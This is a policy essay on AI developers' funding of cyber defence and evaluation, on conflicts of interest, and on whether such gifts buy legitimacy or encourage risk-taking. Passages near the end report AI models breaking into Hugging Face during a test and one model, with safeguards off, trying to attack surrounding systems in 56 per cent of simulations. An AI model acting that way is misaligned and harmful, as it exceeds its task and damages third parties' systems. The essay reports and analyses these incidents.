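When Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, one condition was that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors would not sit on the company's board (WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*). Zico Kolter, a professor who chairs the safety committee, was already one of them. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, joined him in September 2026. Both can attend the company's board meetings but can't vote. Christiano's appointment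 gave the Foundation an independent expert, but the government lost his help with testing. He also advises CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, and the OpenAI Foundation says that because of his new role he now takes no part in CAISI's work on OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations.

The Foundation's wealth creates another conflict of interest. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion of OpenAI shares and rights to more shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If a critical safety study lowered the value of the shares it held by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion, more than 100 times the first round of its AI resilience grants. The Foundation could reduce this conflict by gradually selling shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere, as long as its right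 to appoint directors didn't depend on how many it kept.

Under OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety and security. Not for Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, calls this the most important of 20 concessions that the two states won. It also regrets that the rule doesn't explicitly cover other decisions, such as lobbying. The rule could arguably cover grants for testing OpenAI's models, but it would be hard to prove that a director had turned down a grant for the wrong reason.

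OpenAI has also changed its mission, which in 2023 promised AI that "safely benefits humanity". It later removed "safely", according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. OpenAI could reply that the meaning is the same because a dangerous system wouldn't benefit humanity. If a dispute arose, the California Attorney General (2025), whose office supervises charities in the state, could ask a court to decide.

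People from OpenAI also help to choose the grants. Zaremba, who leads the resilience programme, co-founded the company. The head of the programme for charities and civil society used to be one of its vice-presidents, though the head of life sciences came from an outside grantmaker. An advisory board consulted communities about the Foundation's giving in 2025, but it was temporary and its advice wasn't binding, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Taylor says the resilience programme will support independent testing of AI models, but doesn't say whether testers will need permission to publish. A tester who reported a serious fault in an OpenAI model might be criticising the main asset of the charity that paid for the work. The Foundation could remove much of the doubt by guaranteeing in every grant that researchers may publish whatever they find.

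### The Frontier Model Forum and outside evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum's member companies fund and govern it, much as nuclear operators govern INPO. But the Forum doesn't inspect and grade its members, and no insurer bases premiums on its opinion. Its AI Safety Fund began with more separation from the companies. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that in 2024 OpenAI's non-profit gave $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which has since disbanded. The Forum now manages the AI Safety Fund itself. The researchers it pays may be just as good, but an outside organisation no longer separates them from the companies whose models they study.

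Developers can also influence an evaluator without paying it, because they decide who can test a model before its release. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations but has relied on them for free access. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation, so it had a legitimate reason to check the report for secrets. But a right to approve the whole report also lets a company soften criticism, and readers can't tell whether it has.

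A contract can keep funding secret, as happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI created in 2024 with money from OpenAI. OpenAI received most of the problems and their solutions, and the contract barred Epoch from revealing the arrangement until OpenAI announced a model that did well on the test. Some of the mathematicians who had written the problems didn't know who was paying. Epoch later said that it should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and Epoch set some aside to check the results independently. These precautions help protect the scores, but would have been more convincing if Epoch had been able to announce them from the start.

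There seems to be no equivalent of the Cochrane review for AI evaluations, so nobody knows how much these arrangements affect the results. Researchers could find out by having two groups test the same models, with only one group needing the developers' approval to publish. If that group consistently reported less danger, the developers' influence would be the likely reason.

### Safeguards with evidence behind them

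The most direct evidence on keeping auditors honest comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Their 2013 results showed that these auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit. The factories also polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to know which mattered most, but an AI fund could copy the whole arrangement. Developers would pay the fund, which would choose an evaluator for each model and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

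The Health Effects Institute's record is good evidence for a duty to publish every result, though that evidence comes mostly from one famous case. An AI fund could give a developer, say, 30 days to remove dangerous technical details, but not let it change the conclusions or prevent publication. Adding other funders also seems to help, at least if they don't share the developer's interests. INPO's experience suggests that inspections work better when a poor grade costs a nuclear plant's operator money and a regulator can close the plant.

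Disclosure alone is a much weaker safeguard. Most of the drug trials that favoured their sponsors openly named those sponsors. A panel of respected scientists isn't enough either. The tobacco industry had one, but its lawyers chose some projects without consulting it. In Britain, compulsory payments from gambling companies raised more money and stopped the companies choosing who received it, but it is too early to know whether the research has become less biased.

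The safeguards at the OpenAI Foundation are plausible but mostly untested. Two independent directors can question decisions, but the other nine can outvote them. The safety committee's power to stop a release could be more valuable than anything the Health Effects Institute had. The best evidence of its value would be a case in which the committee delayed a profitable model against the company's wishes. Guaranteed access for evaluators is also a plausible safeguard, because even a publicly funded institute depends on a developer's goodwill if no law entitles it to test the next model.

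## Whether contributions buy legitimacy

A developer that funds defence may win approval and gentler treatment from voters, judges and legislators, even if it never interferes with the people it pays. Some of that approval is fair, because a company that helps a water utility close a hole in its network has done something useful. Critics worry about contributions that buy legitimacy, meaning that they win public or official approval out of proportion to the defence they produce. If a developer spends $5 million on a programme that prevents $20 million of damage, and a grateful legislature then drops a bill that would have made the developer pay $500 million after a later accident, the public is worse off overall.

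Researchers can't measure approval in dollars, so they have to look for behaviour that suggests an exchange. A company that mainly wanted approval would tend to announce gifts soon after an embarrassing incident or shortly before a vote. The organisations it paid would criticise it less or defend it. The company would also cite its gifts when asking for legal favours, such as protection from lawsuits. All of this behaviour can have innocent explanations, so the most convincing studies follow the same company and recipient over time.

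### Charity that follows committee seats

*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) examined whether politics affects corporate charity. It used grants made between 1998 and 2014 by 324 foundations linked to large American companies, and lobbying reports that showed which issues mattered most to each company. When a member of the US House gained committee seats that covered more of those issues, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. When a member left Congress, giving to the district fell for a while. A company's lasting ties to a district, such as having employees who live there, can't explain why its giving rises and falls with committee seats.

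The effect was much weaker for charity than for campaign money. A 10 per cent rise in the number of relevant issues went with about 0.4 per cent more charity, but about 6 per cent more from the company's political action committee, which donates to candidates. Bertrand and colleagues assumed that all the campaign money was political and used it as a yardstick:

political share of charity = 0.040 / 0.637 = 6.3 per cent

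The two numbers are the exact amounts by which charitable giving and campaign giving respond to a committee seat. American companies gave about $18 billion to charity in 2014, so the political part would be $1.13 billion, roughly two and a half times what political action committees gave to candidates. The estimate assumes that a committee seat makes both kinds of gift more useful to the same degree. If it increases the usefulness of campaign money twice as much, the political share of charity doubles to 12.6 per cent.

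Even at the higher figure, most corporate charity was unrelated to committee seats, though some of it may have been meant to please customers or the press. The study also couldn't measure what the companies got in return.

### Grants and comments to regulators

A second study, *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), looked at what recipients do by matching foundation grants with comments on proposed American regulations from 2003 to 2016. Agencies usually have to consider the public's comments before they finalise a rule. A non-profit was 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it money in the previous year. Its comment also resembled the company's more closely than other non-profits' comments did. When a recent recipient had also commented, the agency's explanation of the final rule was closer to what the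 company had written.

The company may have funded groups that already agreed with it, so that they could afford to comment. That is harder to believe when the same company's and group's comments became more alike just after a grant, but the company could have timed its grants to the issues on which the two agreed. Even then, a regulator who didn't know about the grant would mistake the company's allies for independent commenters.

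An association of children's dentists had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay. Around the time Coca-Cola's foundation gave the association $1 million, it began to describe the evidence as unclear.

Recipients of help from AI developers haven't gone quiet in the same way. Stenberg publicly complained about the 45 reports that Anthropic's free scanner sent to curl. Zemlin, whose foundation received Anthropic's money, praised Glasswing, but he may well have thought highly of it anyway. Two people are a very small sample, and repeating the larger study for AI would be difficult. Foundations must list their grants in public tax forms, but companies don't have to disclose who receives their direct gifts, and AI developers have mostly given access to their own models.

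### Reputation and punishment

A good reputation may also reduce a company's punishment. *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019) examined 131 cases in which American companies faced penalties for bribing foreign officials. Companies settle nearly all such cases by negotiating with prosecutors, who are supposed to base the penalty mainly on what the company earned from the bribes. The paper compared penalties with a commercial score for social responsibility that covers about 60 items, including charity, treatment of employees and pollution. For example, a company can gain one point by consistently giving more than 1.5 per cent of its pre-tax earnings to charity.

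A score one point higher went with a penalty 30 per cent lower, or about $6.6 million less. But companies with higher scores might have been penalised less because their bribes were less shocking. To address this, the researchers used only the part of the score that they could predict from the length of the legal code in the company's home state, which should have little to do with bribery abroad. The reduction then rose to 65 per cent, or $14.3 million.

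The larger figure deserves some caution because it relies on 131 cases and on the assumption that a state's legal code affects penalties only through the company's reputation. An earlier version of the research, *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015), put the reduction at only $2 million. Both versions found a reduction, and both favour a halo effect as the explanation, in which people who admire one thing about a defendant judge the rest more kindly. Companies appear to know about this. Hong and colleagues cite research by Cohen and Gurun, who found that companies facing a jury trial direct advertising and good works to the area where the jurors are likely to live.

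The tobacco industry used its research grants in a similar way. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the industry's research council had supported. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) describe the episode in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which compares tobacco and technology companies. They also examined the funding of computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 per cent) had at some time received money directly from a large technology company. Among those who had written about AI ethics, the figure was 19 of 33 (58 per cent).

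These numbers measure how common the money is, not whether it bought anything. The share was also 58 per cent for everyone who worked on AI, so the companies don't seem to have singled out people who study their faults. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the companies intend to influence academics, and they acknowledge that technology has done far more good than tobacco. They argue that researchers who depend on an industry tend to absorb its view of the problem, whatever anyone intends.

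### The order of events in 2026

If developers were buying legitimacy, their largest gifts should follow trouble. The record for 2026 is mixed:

| Date | Contribution | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| March | $12.5 million in joint grants for open-source projects | |
| 7 April | Anthropic's Glasswing, with up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in cash | Anthropic announces Mythos |
| 2 June | | The White House orders federal screening of some frontier models. OpenAI publishes its plan for a federal law |
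| 12 June | | US export controls lead Anthropic to withdraw its newest models |
| 16–21 July | | Hugging Face reports a break-in, and OpenAI admits that its models did it |
| August | Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund, with $35 million in credits | More than 100 organisations sign the open letter on cyber defence |
| 3 September | OpenAI's $1 billion programme | OpenAI starts to release GPT-6 Astra |
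| 30 September | | A Senate hearing considers liability for AI companies |

The June dates come from the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). The March grants and Glasswing came before the summer's break-ins, so they can't have been responses to them, but Glasswing did make the announcement of a dangerous model sound more responsible.

OpenAI's programme fits the suspicion better. It came seven weeks after Hugging Face reported the break-in, and it was a thousand times the size of OpenAI's offer after the attacks on American water systems. The Straits Times' headline, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), linked the pledge to scrutiny of AI safety. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (2026) noted that the pledge came a week after the open letter, which had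 urged frontier developers to provide this kind of help. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence treated as a leadership priority*, thought the letter's timing was no coincidence, because it followed a series of incidents in which models had misbehaved.

However, timing alone can't show why a company gave. In a busy year, many announcements will come soon after something embarrassing by chance. If notable incidents and political events happened at random 26 times a year, about 63 per cent of dates would fall within two weeks of the last one. A gift and the trouble before it can also have the same cause. A more capable model creates more danger, more political attention and more need for defence, so a responsible developer would give most at those times. Incidents also reveal needs that nobody had noticed, which gives companies a good reason to donate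 soon afterwards.

It is just as hard to tell whether the money bought legitimacy. *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gave the company a friendly headline for a pledge made up mostly of credits, but officials did not noticeably soften. Within four weeks of the pledge, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission had accused AI companies of seeking barriers to entry, and Senator Hawley had rejected the exemption from competition law that some of them wanted. Officials might have been even harsher without the pledge, but nobody can observe that.

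A better test would use the committee study's method. Researchers could compare water companies with similar needs and check whether OpenAI was more likely to help those whose legislators sit on the committees that write AI laws. An OpenAI meeting for utilities drew participants from 40 states, according to Help Net Security, so there should be plenty of variation. OpenAI would first have to publish a list of the organisations it helps.

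### What developers have asked for

OpenAI set out its main requests to Congress in June in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It asks for federal pre-emption, meaning that federal law would displace state laws on the same subject. States could still make rules about young people's safety or electricity, but not about the most severe risks of frontier models. This would probably affect New York's RAISE Act, including its charge on developers, and might prevent a state from creating an AI superfund.

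OpenAI says pre-emption should come only with a comprehensive federal law that requires annual outside audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection and penalties for violations. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models before their release. The plan also says that liability law should not provide "blanket safe harbors", meaning complete protection from lawsuits.

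Other parts of the plan are easier on developers. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not stop a release, and if staff shortages made it miss its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The plan calls for the government to invest in AI tools for cyber defence and protection against biological attacks, but it proposes no levy on developers to pay for them. It cites OpenAI's own programme for defenders as an example of what such tools can do, three months before the $1 billion programme. This example is the closest the document comes to linking the company's good works with its legal requests, but it does not offer one in return for the other.

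Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes an explicit exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from injury lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, though not from civil rights or consumer protection laws. Ball thinks private bodies could adapt faster than a government agency. He wants several of them to compete, with safeguards to stop them from lowering their standards to do so.

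This protection would save an average of $50 million a year for a developer with a 1 per cent chance each year of owing $5 billion because a customer misused its model. In return the public would get better safeguards, but the victims of any attack that still happened would have to recover their losses from somebody else. A rule about customers' misuse wouldn't have helped OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's own test caused it.

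Under Ball's plan, a developer would earn protection by taking care, not by making donations. His examples of what certification might involve, such as monitoring for illicit requests and making models harder to trick, all concern the developer's own work. Legislators should keep certification limited to that work. If a certifier also gave credit for grants to hospitals or free access for water companies, a developer with weak safeguards could buy legitimacy with a generous gift.

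### Gifts and campaign money

AI companies and their leaders also spend directly on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. That gift was at least two and a half times all the cash Anthropic is known to have given to open-source projects. If access credits are included at list price, Anthropic's known support for those projects is larger than the gift.

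Campaign money is easier to connect with a political aim than charitable gifts are, and companies must by law disclose much more of it. US companies can deduct charitable gifts from their taxable income but not lobbying or campaign contributions, so taxpayers help to pay for any influence that comes with charity. If OpenAI's $1 billion were as political as the average corporate grant in the committee study, $63 million of it would be political. This is only an illustration, because the study covered foundation grants and OpenAI is mostly discounting its own product. Still, it suggests that a small political element in a very large gift could matter as much as an openly political fund.

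### The reply to the charge

Developers have a strong answer to these criticisms. People ought to approve of a company that does something useful, and the hope of approval is one of the main reasons companies do useful things. If critics treated every gift as a bribe, developers would probably give less. Critics can also give a company credit and still criticise it. The Stimson Center criticises Anthropic's tight control over Mythos, but credits the company with doing slightly more for resilience than a government that had proposed to cut $700 million from its own cybersecurity agency.

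Defences such as patches also work equally well whether the donor wanted to protect a hospital or win political favour. A town whose water company can't afford a security engineer has little reason to refuse help because the helper also enjoys the publicity.

That argument is right about any particular patch, but motive can affect which patches a company pays for. Bertrand and colleagues warn that a mediocre charity in a politically useful district may get money that would have done more good elsewhere. An AI developer that wanted approval might likewise prefer to fund water companies in 40 states rather than an obscure piece of software that they all use, because a member of Congress can visit a water company. It might also prefer a pledge with a large face value to a smaller cash contribution that would do more good. Letting an independent body choose the recipients would remove most of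 this problem, and the developer could still take credit for the total.

Publishing the names of recipients would also help. Disclosure does little to correct biased research, but it should work better here because, in the study of regulators' comments, the harm came largely from officials not knowing who had paid whom.

Defenders of a levy can add that a company earns much less goodwill from a compulsory charge than from a gift. Few people admire a company for paying its taxes, and it can't put pressure on legislators by threatening to stop paying a levy. Anyone who fears that developers are buying legitimacy therefore has a reason to prefer a levy to voluntary programmes.

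But a levy can create a different kind of dependence. American states collect so much from tobacco companies and smokers that a sharp fall in smoking would leave their budgets short. A government that relied on a percentage of AI revenue would have a similar reason to want AI companies to keep growing. The risk would be small for a $1 billion defence programme whose total didn't rise with revenue, and much greater for a large tax that paid for schools and pensions.

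## Whether paying encourages developers to take more risk

A developer that pays for society's defences might become less careful. The payment could legally replace liability, so that an accident would cost the developer nothing extra. The developer's managers could feel that they had done their share. Or the defences could work so well that some precautions were no longer worth their cost. Taking more risk would be sensible in the last case, but would leave the public worse off in the other two. Evidence that developers take more risk after paying is therefore not enough to condemn the payment without knowing why they do so.

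### When skipping a safeguard does harm

In a hypothetical example, a developer can spend $50 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. This lowers the expected harm from $200 million to $100 million, so the safeguard is worth more to society than it costs. A developer under full liability would buy it, because its expected liability would fall by $100 million.

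If the law replaces liability with a flat levy of $200 million, the developer owes the same amount with or without the safeguard, so it has no financial reason to spend $50 million on it. If the law keeps liability and adds the levy on top, the safeguard still saves the developer $100 million in expected damages, so the developer still buys it.

| Rule | Size of the harm | Developer's expected cost with the safeguard | Without it | Does it buy the safeguard? | Should it? |
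|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $10 billion | $150 million | $200 million | Yes | Yes |
| $200 million levy instead of liability | $10 billion | $250 million | $200 million | No | Yes |
| $200 million levy as well as liability | $10 billion | $350 million | $400 million | Yes | Yes |
| Full liability, with better defences | $4 billion | $90 million | $80 million | No | No |

In the last row, society has become more resilient and the harm from an accident has shrunk to $4 billion. The safeguard now prevents only $40 million of expected harm, less than it costs, so skipping it is no longer a social loss. The safeguard breaks even when the harm is $5 billion. An accident is twice as likely without the safeguard, yet the expected harm is $80 million, compared with $100 million when the developer was careful and the defences were weak.

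With the safeguard and no extra defences, the total cost to society is $150 million a year. With the defences and no safeguard, it is $80 million plus the cost of the defences, so the defences are good value only if they cost less than $70 million a year.

A cap on liability, like the one for American nuclear plants, can also lead a developer to skip the safeguard, but for a bad reason. If the law limited the developer's liability to $4 billion, the developer would face the same sums as in the last row and make the same choice. But the harm would still be $10 billion, so society would lose $100 million to save $50 million. A developer that could pay only $4 billion would behave the same way. The developer drops the safeguard in all these cases, so an observer would have to find out whether the harm itself had shrunk to tell them apart.

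Even real resilience justifies only a limited amount of extra risk. If an accident would cause $4 billion of harm, the public is worse off than with the careful developer once the chance of an accident exceeds 2.5 per cent. Some groups can also lose out even if the public is better off on average. If large banks had become much safer and small hospitals had not, the hospitals would face more frequent attacks with the same defences.

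### Fines for late parents

The best-known evidence that a payment can feel like permission comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded how many parents collected their children late at ten private centres over 20 weeks. In the fifth week, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected ten or more minutes late. The other four changed nothing. In the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

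| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness among parents doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. One explanation is that parents had felt a duty to the teachers to be on time, but came to see the fine as the price of a service. That service was cheaper than a babysitter, who earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

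Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on what the parents learned. The contract set closing time at four o'clock but didn't specify a penalty for late pickup. A parent who was often late might have feared that the centre would expel the child. Once the centres announced a small fine, parents had reason to believe that nothing worse would follow. Lateness rose gradually over several weeks, as if parents were testing this, and when the fine ended they still had no reason to fear anything more serious.

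That explanation applies to companies more easily than one based on a feeling of duty. A developer that doesn't know how courts or regulators would treat a catastrophe has some reason to be cautious. If a legislature then introduced a modest levy and nothing else, the developer's lawyers might reasonably conclude that the levy was the worst penalty it faced. A law could prevent this by stating that payment does not change the developer's liability or the regulator's other powers.

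The experiment was small, and Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine would have this effect. They expect a very large one would stop lateness altogether. In *La construction d'une sanction* (2014), Deschamps and Pénin found the opposite result in Asnières-sur-Seine, a French town that began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell by about 40 per cent, from an average of 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013.

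The fine in Asnières rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude children in extreme cases. It also consulted parents beforehand and explained the trouble that lateness caused staff. Any of these differences might explain the result, and lateness was already rare there, at about 0.6 per cent of pick-ups. But the threat of exclusion fits the Haifa explanation well, because parents in Asnières knew they could face something worse than a fine.

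In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation to people in an online survey and asked how late they expected to be. With a fine, people expected to be less late, and they didn't judge lateness to be more acceptable. This is weaker evidence than the two studies of actual pick-ups, because people may not predict their own behaviour accurately. Together, the three studies suggest that a small flat charge with no further penalty can backfire, but doesn't always.

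### Good deeds and later behaviour

Psychologists use the term moral licensing for the tendency to behave worse after doing something good. In an early experiment, people who had just chosen a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. A 2015 meta-analysis by Irene Blanken and two colleagues combined 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a person who had done a good deed would behave worse than a person who hadn't in about 59 per cent of comparisons, rather than the 50 per cent expected if good deeds had no effect.

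There were already reasons to doubt moral licensing. *Three attempts to replicate the moral licensing effect*, by Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues, repeated a well-known experiment in which people who wrote about their own good qualities then gave less to charity. None of the three attempts, with 105, 150 and 940 participants, found this effect.

Journals tend to publish striking results and leave out dull ones, so an average of published studies is too high. In *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this in two ways. One method reduced the moral licensing effect to 0.18 and the other to −0.05, which is practically zero. They suspect the true figure lies in between. They also cite a replication with more than 3,000 participants that found an effect of 0.15.

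In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) repeated experiments drawn at random from the published literature, using samples two and a half times as large as the originals. Licensing appeared in 73 per cent of the original findings but in two of the 25 findings from the repeats, one of them only marginally. Eighteen showed no effect, and the other five showed the reverse, with people behaving better after a good deed.

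All of those repeats took place online, which may matter. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After a correction for unpublished results, the effect was 0.51 when others could observe the participants and −0.01 when they couldn't. The experiments differed in other ways, so observation may not fully explain the gap. But the pattern suggests that people relax after a good deed mainly because others now think well of them, rather than because they think well of themselves.

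If paying does encourage developers to take more risk, a well-publicised gift is more likely to have this effect than a quiet payment. A developer with a good reputation might expect the public to forgive an accident, and research on bribery penalties suggests that prosecutors sometimes do forgive. A compulsory levy earns little admiration, so it should give a developer less reason to expect forgiveness.

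### From people to companies

In the experiments, individuals did something good and made an unrelated decision a few minutes later, usually with little at stake. A frontier developer decides on a release over weeks, with lawyers, written tests and billions of dollars involved, and the staff who arrange free access for water companies may never meet the staff who test the model. These differences should weaken any effect that depends on people feeling good about an earlier act, but not the effect of financial incentives, which companies probably follow more consistently than parents do.

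The experiment closest to a company setting is *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, in which John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 1,500 workers and told some of them about the firm's good works. Those workers were 24 per cent more likely to shirk their main duties, so if 10 in every 100 would have shirked anyway, about 12 would do so after being told. The earlier working paper reported a 20 per cent increase among more than 3,000 workers.

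These workers cheated the firm that was doing good, whereas the fear about AI developers is that the firm will endanger the public. The finding still suggests that engineers who believe their employer is protecting hospitals might be a little less strict about a tedious safety check. But in a survey by Burbano and Chiles (2018), full-time American workers said they would be less willing to lie to an employer that did good works, because they would feel worse about it. The survey recorded only stated intentions, while List and Momeni observed what people did.

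### Insured banks

Deposit insurance offers better evidence about companies. When a government insures deposits, savers get their money back if the bank fails, so they have little reason to avoid a reckless one. If every bank pays the same premium, a bank can take more risk without paying more for either its insurance or its deposits. American savings institutions took such risks in the 1980s. Many were already insolvent but could still attract insured deposits, and some made risky property loans in the hope of recovering. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

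Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache compared data from 61 countries for 1980 to 1997 and found that banking crises were more likely where governments had explicitly insured deposits. The effect was stronger where the cover was generous, where the government ran the scheme, and where banks paid into a fund in advance. The last finding weakens the case for a standing AI fund, which developers would also pay into in advance. However, countries with fragile banks may be more likely to adopt deposit insurance, so the comparison can't establish how much of the difference the insurance caused.

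Loan records from Bolivia, which introduced deposit insurance in 2001, come closer to showing the cause. Vasso Ioannidou and María Fabiana Penas found that banks then became more likely to make loans that they themselves rated as risky. Borrowers paid higher interest on these loans but defaulted more often. The banks evidently knew the loans were risky, so this looks like a response to incentives rather than carelessness from a clear conscience.

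Deposit insurance also has a large benefit, because savers who trust it don't all rush to withdraw their money. Deniz Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Min Zhu studied more than 4,000 listed banks in 96 countries around the 2008 financial crisis. Banks in countries with generous insurance were riskier before the crisis but safer during it. Over the whole period the harm outweighed the benefit, though good supervision reduced the harm.

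Premiums that rise with risk seem to limit the extra risk-taking that insurance encourages. Armen Hovakimian, Edward Kane and Luc Laeven studied banks in 56 countries in the 1990s and found that deposit insurance did less to encourage risk-taking where premiums reflected risk, cover was limited, or depositors shared some of the loss. The countries often combined these features with stronger institutions, so the effects are hard to separate.

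The difference between premiums also has to be large enough to discourage risk. When the United States introduced risk-based premiums for deposit insurance in 1993, the safest banks paid 23 cents per $100 of deposits and the riskiest paid 31. For a bank with $1 billion of deposits, moving from the safest group to the riskiest cost an extra $800,000 a year, which the profit from one successful gamble could cover. After the insurance fund reached its target size, more than nine in ten banks paid nothing from 1996 to 2006, so a bank in that group could become somewhat riskier and still pay nothing.

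For an AI levy to stand in for liability, a developer that skips the $50 million safeguard in the care example must owe at least $50 million more than one that buys it. A difference of $100 million would match the harm prevented, and that difference should fall to $40 million once better defences have reduced the harm to $4 billion. A levy that shrinks when its fund is full should keep this difference, perhaps by giving careful developers a rebate instead of cutting every bill to zero.

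Risk ratings for an AI levy would probably be less accurate than those for banks, because bank regulators can examine capital and past losses on similar loans.

### The release of Astra

OpenAI announced its $1 billion defence programme on 3 September 2026, the day it began to release GPT-6 Astra. The timing makes this a natural first place to look for an example of a company paying for defence and then taking more risk.

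Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. This is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached that level. In tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and turned them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file.

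OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the model's own safeguards as the company's reasons for going ahead. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation OpenAI based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI added monitors that could stop the model mid-task. It also restricted the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

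The document calls helping defenders "a central pillar of our safety approach", but it doesn't mention the $1 billion or argue that water companies and hospitals could now withstand more attacks. OpenAI's announcement of the programme doesn't mention Astra. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented the programme to 300 security leaders at the company's headquarters.

The public record therefore contains no evidence that OpenAI treated the spending as a reason to release the model. That record is OpenAI's own account, though, and the company was unlikely to publicise such a reason. The spending couldn't have been a good reason anyway, because OpenAI planned for defenders to use the money over the following six months, so they had repaired almost nothing with it by the day of the release.

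OpenAI also seems to have acted more cautiously that month, rather than taking more risk. It delayed parts of Astra's development and expected its safeguards to block some legitimate work at first. But the Hugging Face break-in and the political pressure that followed are enough to explain this, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have been even more careful without the programme.

The two announcements are also linked more directly, because OpenAI plans to extend Astra's advanced cyber features to more defenders through Daybreak, the same product that the $1 billion subsidises. In a cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI had argued that limiting the best tools to a few selected organisations would be as wrong as unrestricted release. It also argued that national resilience depends on many kinds of defenders, which makes resilience a reason to share a dangerous ability more widely.

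Wider access may well help defence, since a water company can't repair its systems with a tool it isn't allowed to use. But each new user adds an account that an attacker could steal. If each approved organisation had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing control of its access, the chance of at least one loss that year would be about 18 per cent with 200 organisations and 86 per cent with 2,000. A developer that widens access to help defence should weigh this extra risk against the repairs it expects.

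### Resilience in developers' safety frameworks

OpenAI's framework doesn't offer a discount for defence spending, at least as the company described it in August and September, but resilience does affect whether a model reaches the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many "hardened real-world critical systems", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. If defenders improved those systems enough, the same model would no longer reach the Critical level and would need fewer safeguards.

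In principle this is the harmless kind of relaxation from the care example, because it depends on whether attacks still work, not on how much anyone has paid. But "hardened" could end up describing only the best-defended systems, which might improve until a model no longer threatened them while thousands of small water companies stayed as exposed as before. A developer that relaxed its safeguards at that point would be relying on defences that the most likely victims lacked.

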